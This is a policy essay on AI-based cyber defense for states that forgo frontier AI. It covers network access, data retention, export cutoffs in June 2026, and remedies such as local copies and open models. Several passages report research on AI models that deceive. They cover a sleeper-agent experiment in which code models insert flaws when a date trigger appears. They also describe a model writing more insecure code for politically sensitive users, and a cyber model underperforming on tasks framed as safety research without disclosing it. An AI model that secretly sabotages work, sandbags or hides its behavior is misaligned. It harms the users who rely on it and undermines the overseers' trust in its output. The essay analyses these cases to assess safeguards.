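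The model also needs a map of the network that shows which machines exist, what they run and which can reach which others. Without a map, the model can't determine whether a flawed program controls a substation or something minor. General Aymeric Bonnemaison, who then led France's military cyber command, told members of the Assemblée nationale that defenders have to map their own networks, which is hard because most organizations have added one system on top of another for years (*Audition, à huis clos, du général de division Aymeric Bonnemaison*, 2022). He also said that attackers need months or even years to prepare, because they have to study each target and tailor the attack to it. A finished map would save them much of that time.

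The model needs activity logs to detect an intruder. These logs record who signed in, from where, and what data they moved. A spy could use the same logs to learn which officials handle a trade negotiation and when nobody is watching the network.

Protective software can also collect more than its owner intends. In 2014, antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky correctly identified secret hacking tools as malicious and copied them from the home computer of a US National Security Agency (NSA) employee. Kaspersky said its chief executive had the files deleted, but the American government ordered its agencies to remove the company's products in 2017 and banned their sale in 2024. The United States thus refused a foreign supplier much the same access that an AI guarantor would request from others.

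Finally, software that is supposed to stop a fast attack needs permission to cancel accounts, cut connections and install updates, and with the same powers it could lock out the owner. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike could do this by accident because its customers had given it permission to update their machines. A hostile supplier with the same permission could crash machines on purpose and choose which ones and when.

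### Hunt forward missions

The nearest precedent for letting a protector inside is the American "hunt forward" mission. At a partner's invitation, a team from U.S. Cyber Command, which runs American military cyber operations, flies in and searches the partner's networks alongside local engineers. The command's *Cyber 101* describes the missions as strictly defensive. *Integrating Hunt Forward Operations for Enhanced UK Cyber Campaigning*, Tacita McCoy-Parkhill's commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, counts 22 missions in 17 countries in 2023.

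A protector's access can be deep. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *U.S. conducts first Hunt Forward Operation in Lithuania* (2022), an American team spent three months on Lithuania's key national defense systems and foreign ministry networks. In late 2021 another team went to Ukraine to look for software that Russian hackers might have planted in advance. Within two weeks, the team had grown to more than 40 people. Bonnemaison called its arrival crucial in the weeks before the invasion.

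The host still decides what leaves the country and carries out the repairs. Major General William Hartman, who led the teams, told The Record that they take malicious software and other traces of intruders home only with the host's permission. U.S. European Command's *Partnership in Action* explains that the teams don't remove threats from the host's networks themselves.

In return, the United States gets an early look at tools that attackers may later use against American networks. Hartman's teams immediately passed them on to other agencies and to American security companies, some of which protect millions of machines. Others benefited too, because the missions from 2018 to 2022 led U.S. Cyber Command to publish more than 90 samples of malicious software. The command's public alerts have since tailed off, according to The Record's *As Cyber Command evolves, its novel malware alert system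 fades away*.

But the host can't take back what the visiting teams have learned. They look for weaknesses in the host's network as well as for intruders, and they still know about those weaknesses after they go home.

There is also pressure to use the missions for attack. McCoy-Parkhill wants Britain to place staff in its own hunt teams to spot opportunities for offensive operations, so that the defensive search becomes "the reconnaissance phase of a broader operational cycle". The targets would be hostile states, not the hosts. She acknowledges that a country which invites a defensive search has not agreed to let its network be used to stage attacks. She proposes that Britain and each host agree in advance which data the planners may use, whether they may route operations through machines in the host's territory, and when they must tell the host. An AI security assurance would need clauses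 on the same three points.

French officers have been openly wary. Bonnemaison told the parliamentary committee that the American policy was "relatively aggressive" because it gave the Americans access to the networks of countries that asked for help. He agreed that it had greatly helped Ukraine and reassured several countries in eastern Europe. But he also described it as a way of getting inside those networks, and said the marked American presence served American diplomacy.

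France can be wary because it has a large cyber command of its own. Its present commander, General Emmanuel Naëgelen, said in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, du général de division aérienne Emmanuel Naëgelen* (2026) that he expected AI to help secure the code in weapons and command systems. He thought the important thing was to have capable models and the computing power to run them. A state that had forgone the most capable models might have to show the code in its weapons to someone else's models to get the same benefit.

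An AI guarantor that promised to stop fast attacks would also need more than a hunt team does.

| | Hunt forward team | AI defense that runs all the time |
|---|---|---|
| How long access lasts | Weeks or months | As long as the protection does |
| Who changes the network | The host's engineers | The software, under rules agreed beforehand |
| What leaves the country | Traces of intruders, with permission | Potentially all the code and logs the model reads, unless it runs locally |
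| How the host keeps watch | Its engineers sit beside the visitors | It reviews thousands of automated actions, mostly afterward |

Hunt forward missions therefore show that states will give a trusted protector temporary access, but they are weaker evidence that states would allow continuing access.

### What defenders already share with AI companies

NATO is now taking on some of this exposure itself. Its Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, and those institutions have used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. A token is a short piece of text, and the figure covers both what users send and what the models write back. At ten tokens a line, that is enough to read the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines of code, the core of a widely used operating system, 750 times. The amount of distinct information is much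 smaller, because AI agents often reread the same material.

The total also doesn't show how sensitive the material is. When Techzine reported on talks between NATO and OpenAI in March 2026, OpenAI was considering only NATO's unclassified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had at first seemed to mean all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson corrected him.

The old division of responsibility has survived so far. NATO's agency uses the models for the alliance's own institutions, while the French, German and Polish cyber agencies have separate access. Zorz describes how Polish researchers used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software from MikroTik, a network equipment maker. The researchers directed the work and checked the results on real systems, and MikroTik released the fixes. Ukraine, whose digital ministry uses the same program to defend civilian infrastructure, is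 closer to being a forgoing state.

Anthropic's equivalent, Project Glasswing, gave selected organizations early access to Mythos. They too do much of the searching themselves. By June the group had grown to roughly 200 organizations (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

This design lets forgoing states avoid much of the access problem. When the maker of an operating system finds a flaw and releases an update, Indonesia can install it without showing anyone its network. A guarantor could protect many countries at once by helping to repair the software they all use. It would need standing access only for what is particular to one state, such as a tax system built for its own laws or the connections between its power stations.

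The drawback is that the same tools also reach governments that attack. The Glasswing participants included the American government. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefed American agencies and the other Five Eyes governments in April on its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. Those governments run both offensive and defensive cyber operations, and a model that finds flaws can be used for either. Lifländer said of AI in general that a system that learns to defend one network could also learn to penetrate another.

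### Who learns of a flaw first

If the model runs on its developer's servers, the electricity company sends its code there, and the developer can keep a copy of both the code and the model's answer. The developer may then have a description of a security flaw in another country's power grid as soon as the company does, and long before the company has fixed it. If the developer's monitoring software scans the answer before the company receives it, the developer could learn of the flaw first.

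Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company needed the data to study and counter jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards), and that the policy hurt it with customers.

To tell a defender from a thief, Anthropic has to look at who is asking and whose code it is, because the request itself can be the same. The suspected jailbreak that led the American government to act against Fable 5 that month consisted, as Anthropic understood it, essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, a request defenders make every day. If Anthropic promised a forgoing state never to look, it would be much less likely to notice a thief who had stolen that state's password. OpenAI similarly made "preserving visibility and control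 in deployment" one of the five pillars of its April 2026 cyber plan.

The danger of the retained copy depends partly on how quickly the customer installs fixes. Suppose the electricity company takes 45 days to test a fix and install it at every substation. Anyone who steals the developer's copy during the 30 days it exists can use it against a grid that is still vulnerable. If the company needs only 5 days, the copy is dangerous for those 5 days and mostly harmless after that.

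The developer's own government may be able to get the data too. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities can use a warrant or court order to obtain data that American companies control, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 French senators asked a Microsoft executive to guarantee that the company would never hand over French citizens' data without French approval, and he said he couldn't. Chinese rules on security flaws are stricter. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and the rules largely forbid passing undisclosed flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker.

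An agency that learns of a flaw may exploit it instead of reporting it. The NSA found a flaw in Windows, built a hacking tool called EternalBlue to exploit it, and reportedly used the tool for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organizations were slow to install it, and three months later the Russian hackers behind the NotPetya malware used EternalBlue to help it spread. American agencies now follow published rules on disclosing flaws, but they can still keep a flaw secret if they consider it valuable enough.

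An AI assurance could keep any flaw the guarantor finds through its access out of that process, and require the guarantor to tell the owner at once and nobody else until the flaw is repaired. The clause would be hard to enforce, since the guarantor could claim to have discovered the same flaw independently. Sometimes the claim would be true, because a model that can find a flaw for the owner can often find it for an intelligence agency too.

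### A model that works for someone else

Even if the developer never looks at the data, the model may favor the country that supplied it. Researchers say a model has a hidden loyalty when it secretly serves someone other than the user. In a defensive model, this could be as simple as overlooking one kind of flaw.

States have used older security technology to spy on its buyers. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company whose encryption machines more than 120 countries bought over the decades. The agencies rigged machines so that they could read customers' messages, including those of NATO members such as Italy and Turkey.

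In the best-known test of an AI model for something similar, published in November 2025, CrowdStrike examined R1, a downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers gave R1 programming tasks and varied the details about who the code was for. Without any politically sensitive detail, 19 percent of its programs contained serious flaws. When the researchers mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent. When the code was for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused about 45 percent of the time, even though its written reasoning sometimes contained a complete plan for the program.

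CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek probably hadn't deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. The insecure code might be a side effect of training it to follow Chinese political rules. CrowdStrike is an American firm that sells security, R1 is now an old model, and an increase of 8 percentage points is far from a reliable weapon. But a power company in Tibet would be just as exposed whether the cause was sabotage or an accident, and without a comparison like CrowdStrike's, it would probably attribute the flaws to ordinary programming errors.

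American models can also perform worse depending on how people describe the task. SecurityWeek reports that an OpenAI cyber model met fewer of a test's hidden goals when the task was described as AI safety research, and often didn't disclose the shortfall. A defender therefore can't assume that a model is making its best effort, even when foreign policy isn't involved.

A developer could also build in such behavior deliberately. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior in the largest models. Training the models against examples of the behavior could teach them to recognize their trigger more precisely and hide the behavior better.

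This evidence proves that hidden loyalties are possible, but not that any government has put one in a defensive model. A guarantor that tried this would take a considerable risk, since one confirmed case would discredit its companies everywhere. However, Crypto AG's owners ran a similar risk for decades and kept the secret well enough to keep selling machines.

### Ways to limit the exposure

A forgoing state could run the model on its own computers, cut off from the internet, so that neither the developer nor its government received the code and logs. NATO took this approach in November 2025 when it bought a version of Google's cloud services that runs without an outside connection. Isolation would not have prevented the behavior CrowdStrike found in R1, because the researchers were using a downloaded copy. The state would also need regular updates to keep up with attackers, and each update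 could introduce a new hidden behavior.

The guarantor, too, has reasons to resist sharing a frontier model's weights. A state that held them could strip out the model's safeguards, and would have much of what it had promised to give up. The guarantor could instead install the model in sealed hardware that the state houses but can't open. That would protect the weights but prevent the state from checking them.

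Inspection has a mixed record. From 2010, British specialists examined equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, at a center that Huawei paid for and British officials oversaw. In 2019 the center's oversight board could offer only limited assurance. The specialists had found serious engineering defects, and they struggled to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

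A trained model is harder to inspect because its behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. A forgoing state should therefore ask for access to the weights and training data, but it would still be looking for something that the guarantor had strong reason to hide well.

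Testing the model on planted flaws could easily fail to expose deliberate omissions. Suppose the model misses 20 percent of all flaws by mistake and deliberately ignores one rare kind, which makes up 1 percent of them. A test with 50 randomly chosen flaws has about a 39 percent chance of including any of that kind. If the model missed one, that would look like one of the 10 or so mistakes expected in the test.

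Using several suppliers is a better way to catch deliberate omissions. Suppose a disloyal model finds 80 flaws in a government's code but reports only 75. If a second model independently finds 80 percent of all flaws, it should report about 4 of the 5 that the first withheld. ENISA and CERT-EU have already used models from several developers in their review, and NATO's agency says it will evaluate competing products, though mainly to control costs.

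But every additional supplier is another party that sees the code. If each has a 3 percent chance a year of leaking or misusing it, using two raises the risk to about 6 percent. Two American companies also answer to the same government, so they may not be independent checks on each other. A Chinese and an American model would check each other better, but using both would reveal the state's weaknesses to both of the powers it fears.

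Narrow tools reduce the damage that any supplier can do. The European review, for example, tested source code but not live applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). A state could let a foreign model read selected code but not the network map, and have its own engineers install every fix. It could first remove names and places, so that a model with a reason to treat one customer worse would have less information to identify that customer. It could also analyze its logs at home with a smaller model, which fits OpenAI's advice to use cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. However, comments and variable names may still reveal whose code it is, and a smaller model may miss a skilled intruder.

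With all four safeguards in place, a middle power could get a good deal of help at moderate risk. A foreign frontier model would review selected code, but the state would keep its maps and logs at home, and only its own staff or simple, well-tested software could disconnect anything important. NATO members could accept this without changing the way they work, and some are already close to it. But the guarantor couldn't then promise to stop an attack that takes three hours, because its best systems wouldn't be allowed to see the network or act on it. The forgoing state would have to grant the access it has most reason to refuse in order to get that promise.

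## What happens when protection is withdrawn

A state that lets a guarantor's AI defend its networks comes to depend on the guarantor to keep supplying it. American allies learned in June 2026 that this supply can stop suddenly, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreigner from its two most advanced models.

### Eighteen days in June

Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model for finding and exploiting software flaws, and only approved organizations could use it. Fable 5 was the public version, with stronger safeguards. At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June (11:21 pm in Brussels), Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.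 Its older models kept working.

Anthropic said in its statement that night that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had reportedly raised it, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior government official blamed the export controls on how the company had responded to problems with the release. The administration also worried more broadly that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models.

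Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

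Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. An allied government judging whether the order was necessary probably had even less evidence. The order may have been justified, since a model that hostile hackers can easily misuse is dangerous to allies too, but the allies had to take that justification on trust.

Around the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, its early-access program for Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body to use the model. The order blocked this less than two weeks later. According to Constantin, some of the program's early members, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept an older preview version.

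The British prime minister's office spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption from the restrictions, but a source said there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). American officials indicated that they would more likely lift the restrictions for all countries at once. Britain's freedom to make its own deals with Washington on access to models did not help in June, though according to the New Statesman (2026) it was why even some British opponents of Brexit had privately come to welcome being outside the EU.

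The European Commission appealed for cooperation. Henna Virkkunen, its commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe remained a reliable partner and was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. The head of Bitkom, a German industry association, complained more bluntly in News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) that Germany and Europe depended on the American government's goodwill for access to the strongest models.

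### Who got access back

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) said the group had more than 100 members, including many of the largest American companies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to watch for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

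Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations, and ENISA had to negotiate for access until September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

| User | Model | Access | Wait after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 US organizations | Mythos 5 | 26 June | 14 days |
| The public, worldwide | Fable 5 | 1 July | 19 days |
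| ENISA | Mythos 5 | Confirmed 10 September | About 90 days |

The easing on 26 June matters for any future assurance because it showed that the government could separate trusted defenders from the general public within two weeks. The government could have included allied power companies and cyber agencies among those defenders, but it chose to include only Americans.

By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it gave to neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute. Kelly (2026) notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. No export order was in force by then. A protected state can therefore keep the access it has and still fall behind because the supplier doesn't offer it the next version.

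Neither body relied entirely on one supplier. The British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA had access to that model too. But a second American supplier is only a partial safeguard. On the day the government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the same government's request.

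NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 July, soon after these decisions. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European allies as frustrated by the policy changes and demanding access while they built their own military AI. The official program was expected to barely mention the subject. At the G7 summit in June, governments had discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a security gap between the countries inside it and everyone else. Forgoing states would presumably want to join, and an assurance could promise them a place.

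### A mild test

The United States had never promised Britain or the EU access to these models, so it didn't break an assurance in June. The order also cut off Americans' access, at least at first, and it lasted only 18 days. So the case doesn't show that an American government would break a formal promise, or that it would cut off an ally to extract a concession.

Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *The Moonshot* that the order was a response to a domestic cybersecurity concern. The administration used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his view, it did not seriously consider the effect on other countries. This is more reassuring than hostility in one way, since nobody was trying to hurt the Europeans. It is also less reassuring, because a friendly country can try to avoid giving offense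 but can do little to avoid being overlooked.

A formal promise would have given allied diplomats something to cite, and officials a reason to think about allies before they signed the letter. But a guarantor would probably insist on an exception for national security, as states do in trade. The main global trade agreement lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. In 2018 the United States used national security to justify tariffs on steel from Canada and the EU, and it later rejected a World Trade Organization panel's ruling against them.

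A narrower exception would help. An assurance could require the guarantor to give written reasons for any suspension, let vetted defenders keep their access during an emergency, and renew the suspension every few days or let it lapse. The guarantor could still ignore these rules, but it would have a harder time justifying ignoring them, because none would stop it from acting quickly against a real danger.

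Eighteen days is a long time for a country to lose a model that its defenses run on, though it would be a short interruption for most businesses. The FBI describes AI-enabled attackers who have gained control of a network in under three hours, and the suspension lasted about 430 hours. Because the cutoff was public, any attacker could have known when it began. Nobody appears to have exploited it in a major attack, perhaps because few organizations outside the original program depended on such new models yet. A state that had relied on them for years would have had much more to lose.

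### Losing a supplier inside NATO

In 1962, as in June 2026, the United States made a decision for its own reasons and a NATO ally suffered for it. Britain had canceled its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and arranged to buy an American one called Skybolt. Late in 1962 the United States canceled Skybolt, mainly because of its cost and poor test results. This left Britain with no modern way to deliver its nuclear weapons in the years ahead.

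Britain recovered within weeks. That December, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan persuaded President Kennedy to sell it submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Macmillan had some bargaining power because Britain made its own warheads, could build the submarines and hosted an American submarine base in Scotland.

Congress stopped arms sales to Turkey from February 1975 in response to its invasion of Cyprus. The embargo hurt the Turkish forces, which relied heavily on American equipment. Turkey responded by suspending operations at most American bases on its territory and investing in its own arms industry. Congress ended the embargo in 1978.

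Both countries could respond because they had kept forces, industries and bases. Article 3 obliges NATO members to maintain such capacity. *NATO After Ankara* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes the European allies and Canada as spending more to fill gaps left by a declining American role.

AI is one of the gaps. In a November brief, ICDS (2026) argues that European allies must be able to use AI, especially advanced models, in defense without the United States, and that this will require building an entire European AI industry. French leaders drew a similar conclusion in June and called for faster support for the French developer Mistral.

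On the night of 12 June, Germany and Denmark had no better substitute for Mythos than a forgoing state would have had. But a NATO member can respond to a cutoff by building the missing capability, and its allies will encourage it to do so. A forgoing state would have promised not to build that capability, and if it kept its promise, it would continue to depend on the supplier that had just cut it off.

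### Leverage without a threat

A guarantor that can withdraw protection may win concessions without ever doing so, or even mentioning it. Suppose a state would be 100 units of value worse off without protection. Its guarantor asks it to buy American aircraft, or to drop an investigation into an American company. The government thinks refusing would raise the chance of a cutoff by 5 percentage points. Refusing therefore carries an expected loss of 5 units, and the government will agree to any request that would leave it worse off by less than that.

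When a guarantor asks a protected government for a favor, the most the government will concede is Δ*p* × *L*, where *L* is its loss from a cutoff and Δ*p* is how much more likely it thinks a cutoff becomes if it refuses. The guarantor can benefit from this without making a threat, and its officials may sincerely believe they have only asked a favor.

*L* grows as the state moves more of its hospitals, banks and ministries onto the guarantor's systems, and shrinks if the state has a substitute. If a second-best system would recover 80 percent of the loss, *L* falls from 100 to 20, and the most the state will concede falls from 5 units to 1. The defenses that NATO members maintain under Article 3 therefore help them in their dealings with Washington as well as against Moscow.

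Δ*p* depends on what governments believe. The June order probably made a cutoff seem more likely, but that alone doesn't create leverage. A state gains nothing by giving way if the cutoff would come anyway for domestic American reasons. On Leicht's account, the June order was such a case. But a government can't easily tell whether giving way would help, so it may do so to be safe. Just after Europeans lost their supply, Virkkunen insisted that Europe was a reliable partner.

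The United States has also withheld help openly. In early March 2025, after Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarreled in public, it paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence. It resumed both about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine could hold out that week because it had its own army and drone industry, as well as European suppliers. The week would have been much harder to survive if the guarantor's software had been running Ukraine's air defenses.

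This kind of leverage is limited because using it frightens other customers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reads the June order as a message to the rest of the world not to build its future on American AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* similarly argues that the order branded allies as adversaries and gave them another reason to seek independence. The administration may have lifted the order partly because it wants to export American AI. The risk of losing customers is probably the best protection that dependent states have at present. But it works only while customers can leave, and a state that had renounced frontier AI could turn only to another leading power.

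### Access that is harder to cut off

Tom Davidson's Forethought plan for middle powers has kill switches as a late-stage measure, but it also includes several more ordinary steps that a state could take without developing a frontier model. Middle powers could host data centers for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access. They could adopt AI widely, so that the companies would lose more revenue by cutting them off. Once the companies sell shares to the public, governments could buy large stakes in exchange for further guarantees.

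Wide adoption is the least convincing of these defenses. It raises the supplier's loss from a cutoff, but it also raises *L*. If a country provides 2 percent of a company's revenue but runs most of its public services on the company's models, the country is the more dependent of the two.

Having data centers at home gives a country limited protection. The June order applied to foreigners wherever they or the machines were, so a data center in Norway running Fable 5 for Norwegians would also have had to switch it off unless its operators defied Washington. Davidson's better argument is that a company with data centers abroad can bargain harder with its own government. But Anthropic had plenty of reasons to bargain in June and still complied the same evening.

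Guarantees from the government would be worth more than a company's, but they can also fail. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's nuclear power station at Tarapur for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the export rules in 1978, and the American supply ended. The station kept running because France took over the supply in 1982.

A stronger version of the idea would have states stockpile models as they stockpile oil. After Arab producers cut off oil to several Western countries in 1973, importers founded the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold reserves equal to at least 90 days of net imports. A forgoing state could hold a working copy of the guarantor's defensive model in sealed hardware on its own soil, with a legal right to keep running it during a dispute. Unlike oil, the copy would never run out, but it would become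 outdated. If new attack tools took six months to overtake it, the state would have roughly six months to negotiate or find another supplier, whereas in June it would have had no time. The guarantor would have to give up the ability to switch the copy off remotely, which it may be reluctant to do.

Buying shares does less for security. A shareholder can't overrule an export order, and even Amazon's large stake in Anthropic didn't keep the models running. Shares could still be a sensible investment, because a country that AI makes relatively poorer would at least own part of the companies growing richer. But they would also give the guarantor something else to withhold. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and they could freeze a stake in an AI company too.

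### Models that nobody can recall

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and once a state has a copy, no government can take it back. The strongest open-weight models come mainly from China and are some months behind the best American ones. Before the June order, Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommended a similar approach, advising middle powers to combine modest models of their own with several separate deals to import the best ones. It also warned them against building frontier models at all costs.

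A state that relied on open models would be using older ones, roughly seven months behind new American models if Finke's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models applies. ENISA waited about three months for Mythos 5, so by that estimate it did better by waiting than it would have by relying on open models alone. But its access depended on long negotiations that could have failed, whereas a state can download an open model without anyone's permission.

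For much of a country's defense, seven months is tolerable. Many ARTEX attackers use cheap Chinese models, so defenders with the same models would have comparable tools. A state would be most exposed to attackers with newer models, especially a leading AI power with unreleased ones. This is also where an assurance would matter most. Open models therefore reduce *L* considerably, but not to near zero.

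Open models can still treat some users worse than others after they are downloaded, as CrowdStrike found with DeepSeek's R1. A state that relies on open models also depends on their developers to keep publishing them. Existing copies would remain, but if Chinese companies stopped releasing new weights, the seven-month gap would grow.

A state that forgoes frontier AI could probably still use an open model, depending on how the agreement defines frontier AI. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would leave the state free to download one and adapt it to its own tax system or power grid, but a ban on possessing models above a certain capability might not. States that forgo frontier AI should press for the limit on training, because a capability ban would take away their best fallback as open models improved.

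### Bargaining with chips

Some middle powers could answer a cutoff with one of their own. The Netherlands could stop selling chip-making machines, and South Korea could stop selling memory chips. They could make this threat while still forgoing frontier AI, and it would be much more credible than a threat to destroy American data centers.

Stopping Dutch exports would work slowly, however. American companies could keep using the chips they already had and would feel the shortage over months or years. The US government can switch off a model in an evening. In a dispute as short as the one in June, the Dutch would have lost access, debated a response and regained access before any American company missed a delivery.

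The United States could also retaliate, since the Dutch machines contain American parts, including a light source made in California. Most potential forgoing states have no such industry. Indonesia and Brazil could use this remedy only if the Dutch or the Koreans were willing to take a considerable risk on their behalf.

For the few countries that do have a place in the supply chain, that position is more useful as something to trade before protection is withdrawn. Chatham House suggests that middle powers negotiate formal partnerships in which they offer AI companies specialized capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. The Dutch or Korean government could ask for the local reserve copy described above as part of such a deal.

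### The 500-billion-dollar alternative

Leicht's essay estimates that the most ambitious remedy, a frontier developer that belongs to allied democracies, would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. Of that, $275 to $300 billion would buy about three million advanced AI chips and the data centers to hold them, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, and about $25 billion would buy the useful parts of existing companies such as Mistral. Leicht says his computing figures could be off by a lot, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

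The founding members would be the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. He doubts those three would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. The developer would work like a private company, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it. Taxpayers would carry most of the early risk and own much of the result.

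At 125 billion dollars a year, the project would cost the EU, Canada and Australia about 0.5 percent of their combined output, a third of NATO's target for infrastructure, cyber defense and related spending. They could afford that, but they may not be able to keep the coalition together. Leicht expects the United States to press members on trade and defense, and to tempt individual countries away with better offers. If the project depended on five governments, each with an independent 90 percent chance of staying in for four years, the chance that all five would stay would be about 59 percent. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start, in a form that they couldn't take back.

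The project would also need American chips, at least at first. Leicht budgets for the equivalent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and an export order like the one in June could block their delivery.

Experts disagree about whether middle powers should try to build frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues, who favor pooled development, point to more than 20 billion euros of planned European computing capacity, but that is only around a twentieth of Leicht's figure. Davidson advises against trying because he thinks catching up would be very hard. Leicht says his essay can be read either as a plan or as proof that no such plan could work. The pseudonymous writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, objects that Leicht's essay risks becoming a case for doing nothing.

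A forgoing state could not take part, because it would have renounced building frontier AI. This is the only remedy considered here that plainly breaks the bargain, and the only one that would fully replace what a guarantor can withdraw. Leicht would let outside countries pay for access without getting a vote, but a guarantor would probably object to a forgoing state financing a rival. The state might still benefit if other countries succeeded, because it would then have a third possible supplier. But it would be relying on other countries to refuse the deal it had accepted, and the more states accepted, the fewer alternatives any of them would have.

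### Keeping a way back

An assurance could release the protected state from its promise if the guarantor withdrew protection. The NPT lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. An AI agreement could set a more objective test, such as a cutoff of protection lasting more than 30 days.

This formally restores the position of a NATO member, which can always build what it lacks. The state could start on day 31, but on Leicht's schedule it would not have a frontier developer until about four years later, and then only if it could find partners and chips. For most of that time it would have neither the protection nor a replacement. A guarantor could foresee this, so the state's right to resume would do little to deter the guarantor from withdrawing.

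The state could shorten the gap by keeping researchers and large data centers busy with work the agreement allows, such as medicine, weather forecasting and running open models. If that reduced the gap from four years to one, losing protection would harm the state much less, and the guarantor would have less leverage over it in the meantime.

The guarantor would see the same data centers as a frontier program ready to start. The United States has accepted a similar capability in Japan, which has tonnes of separated plutonium under international inspection and could probably build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly. Washington tolerated that in an ally it had known for decades. It might be less tolerant of India or Brazil, which host no American troops to reassure either side and would need the reserve more.
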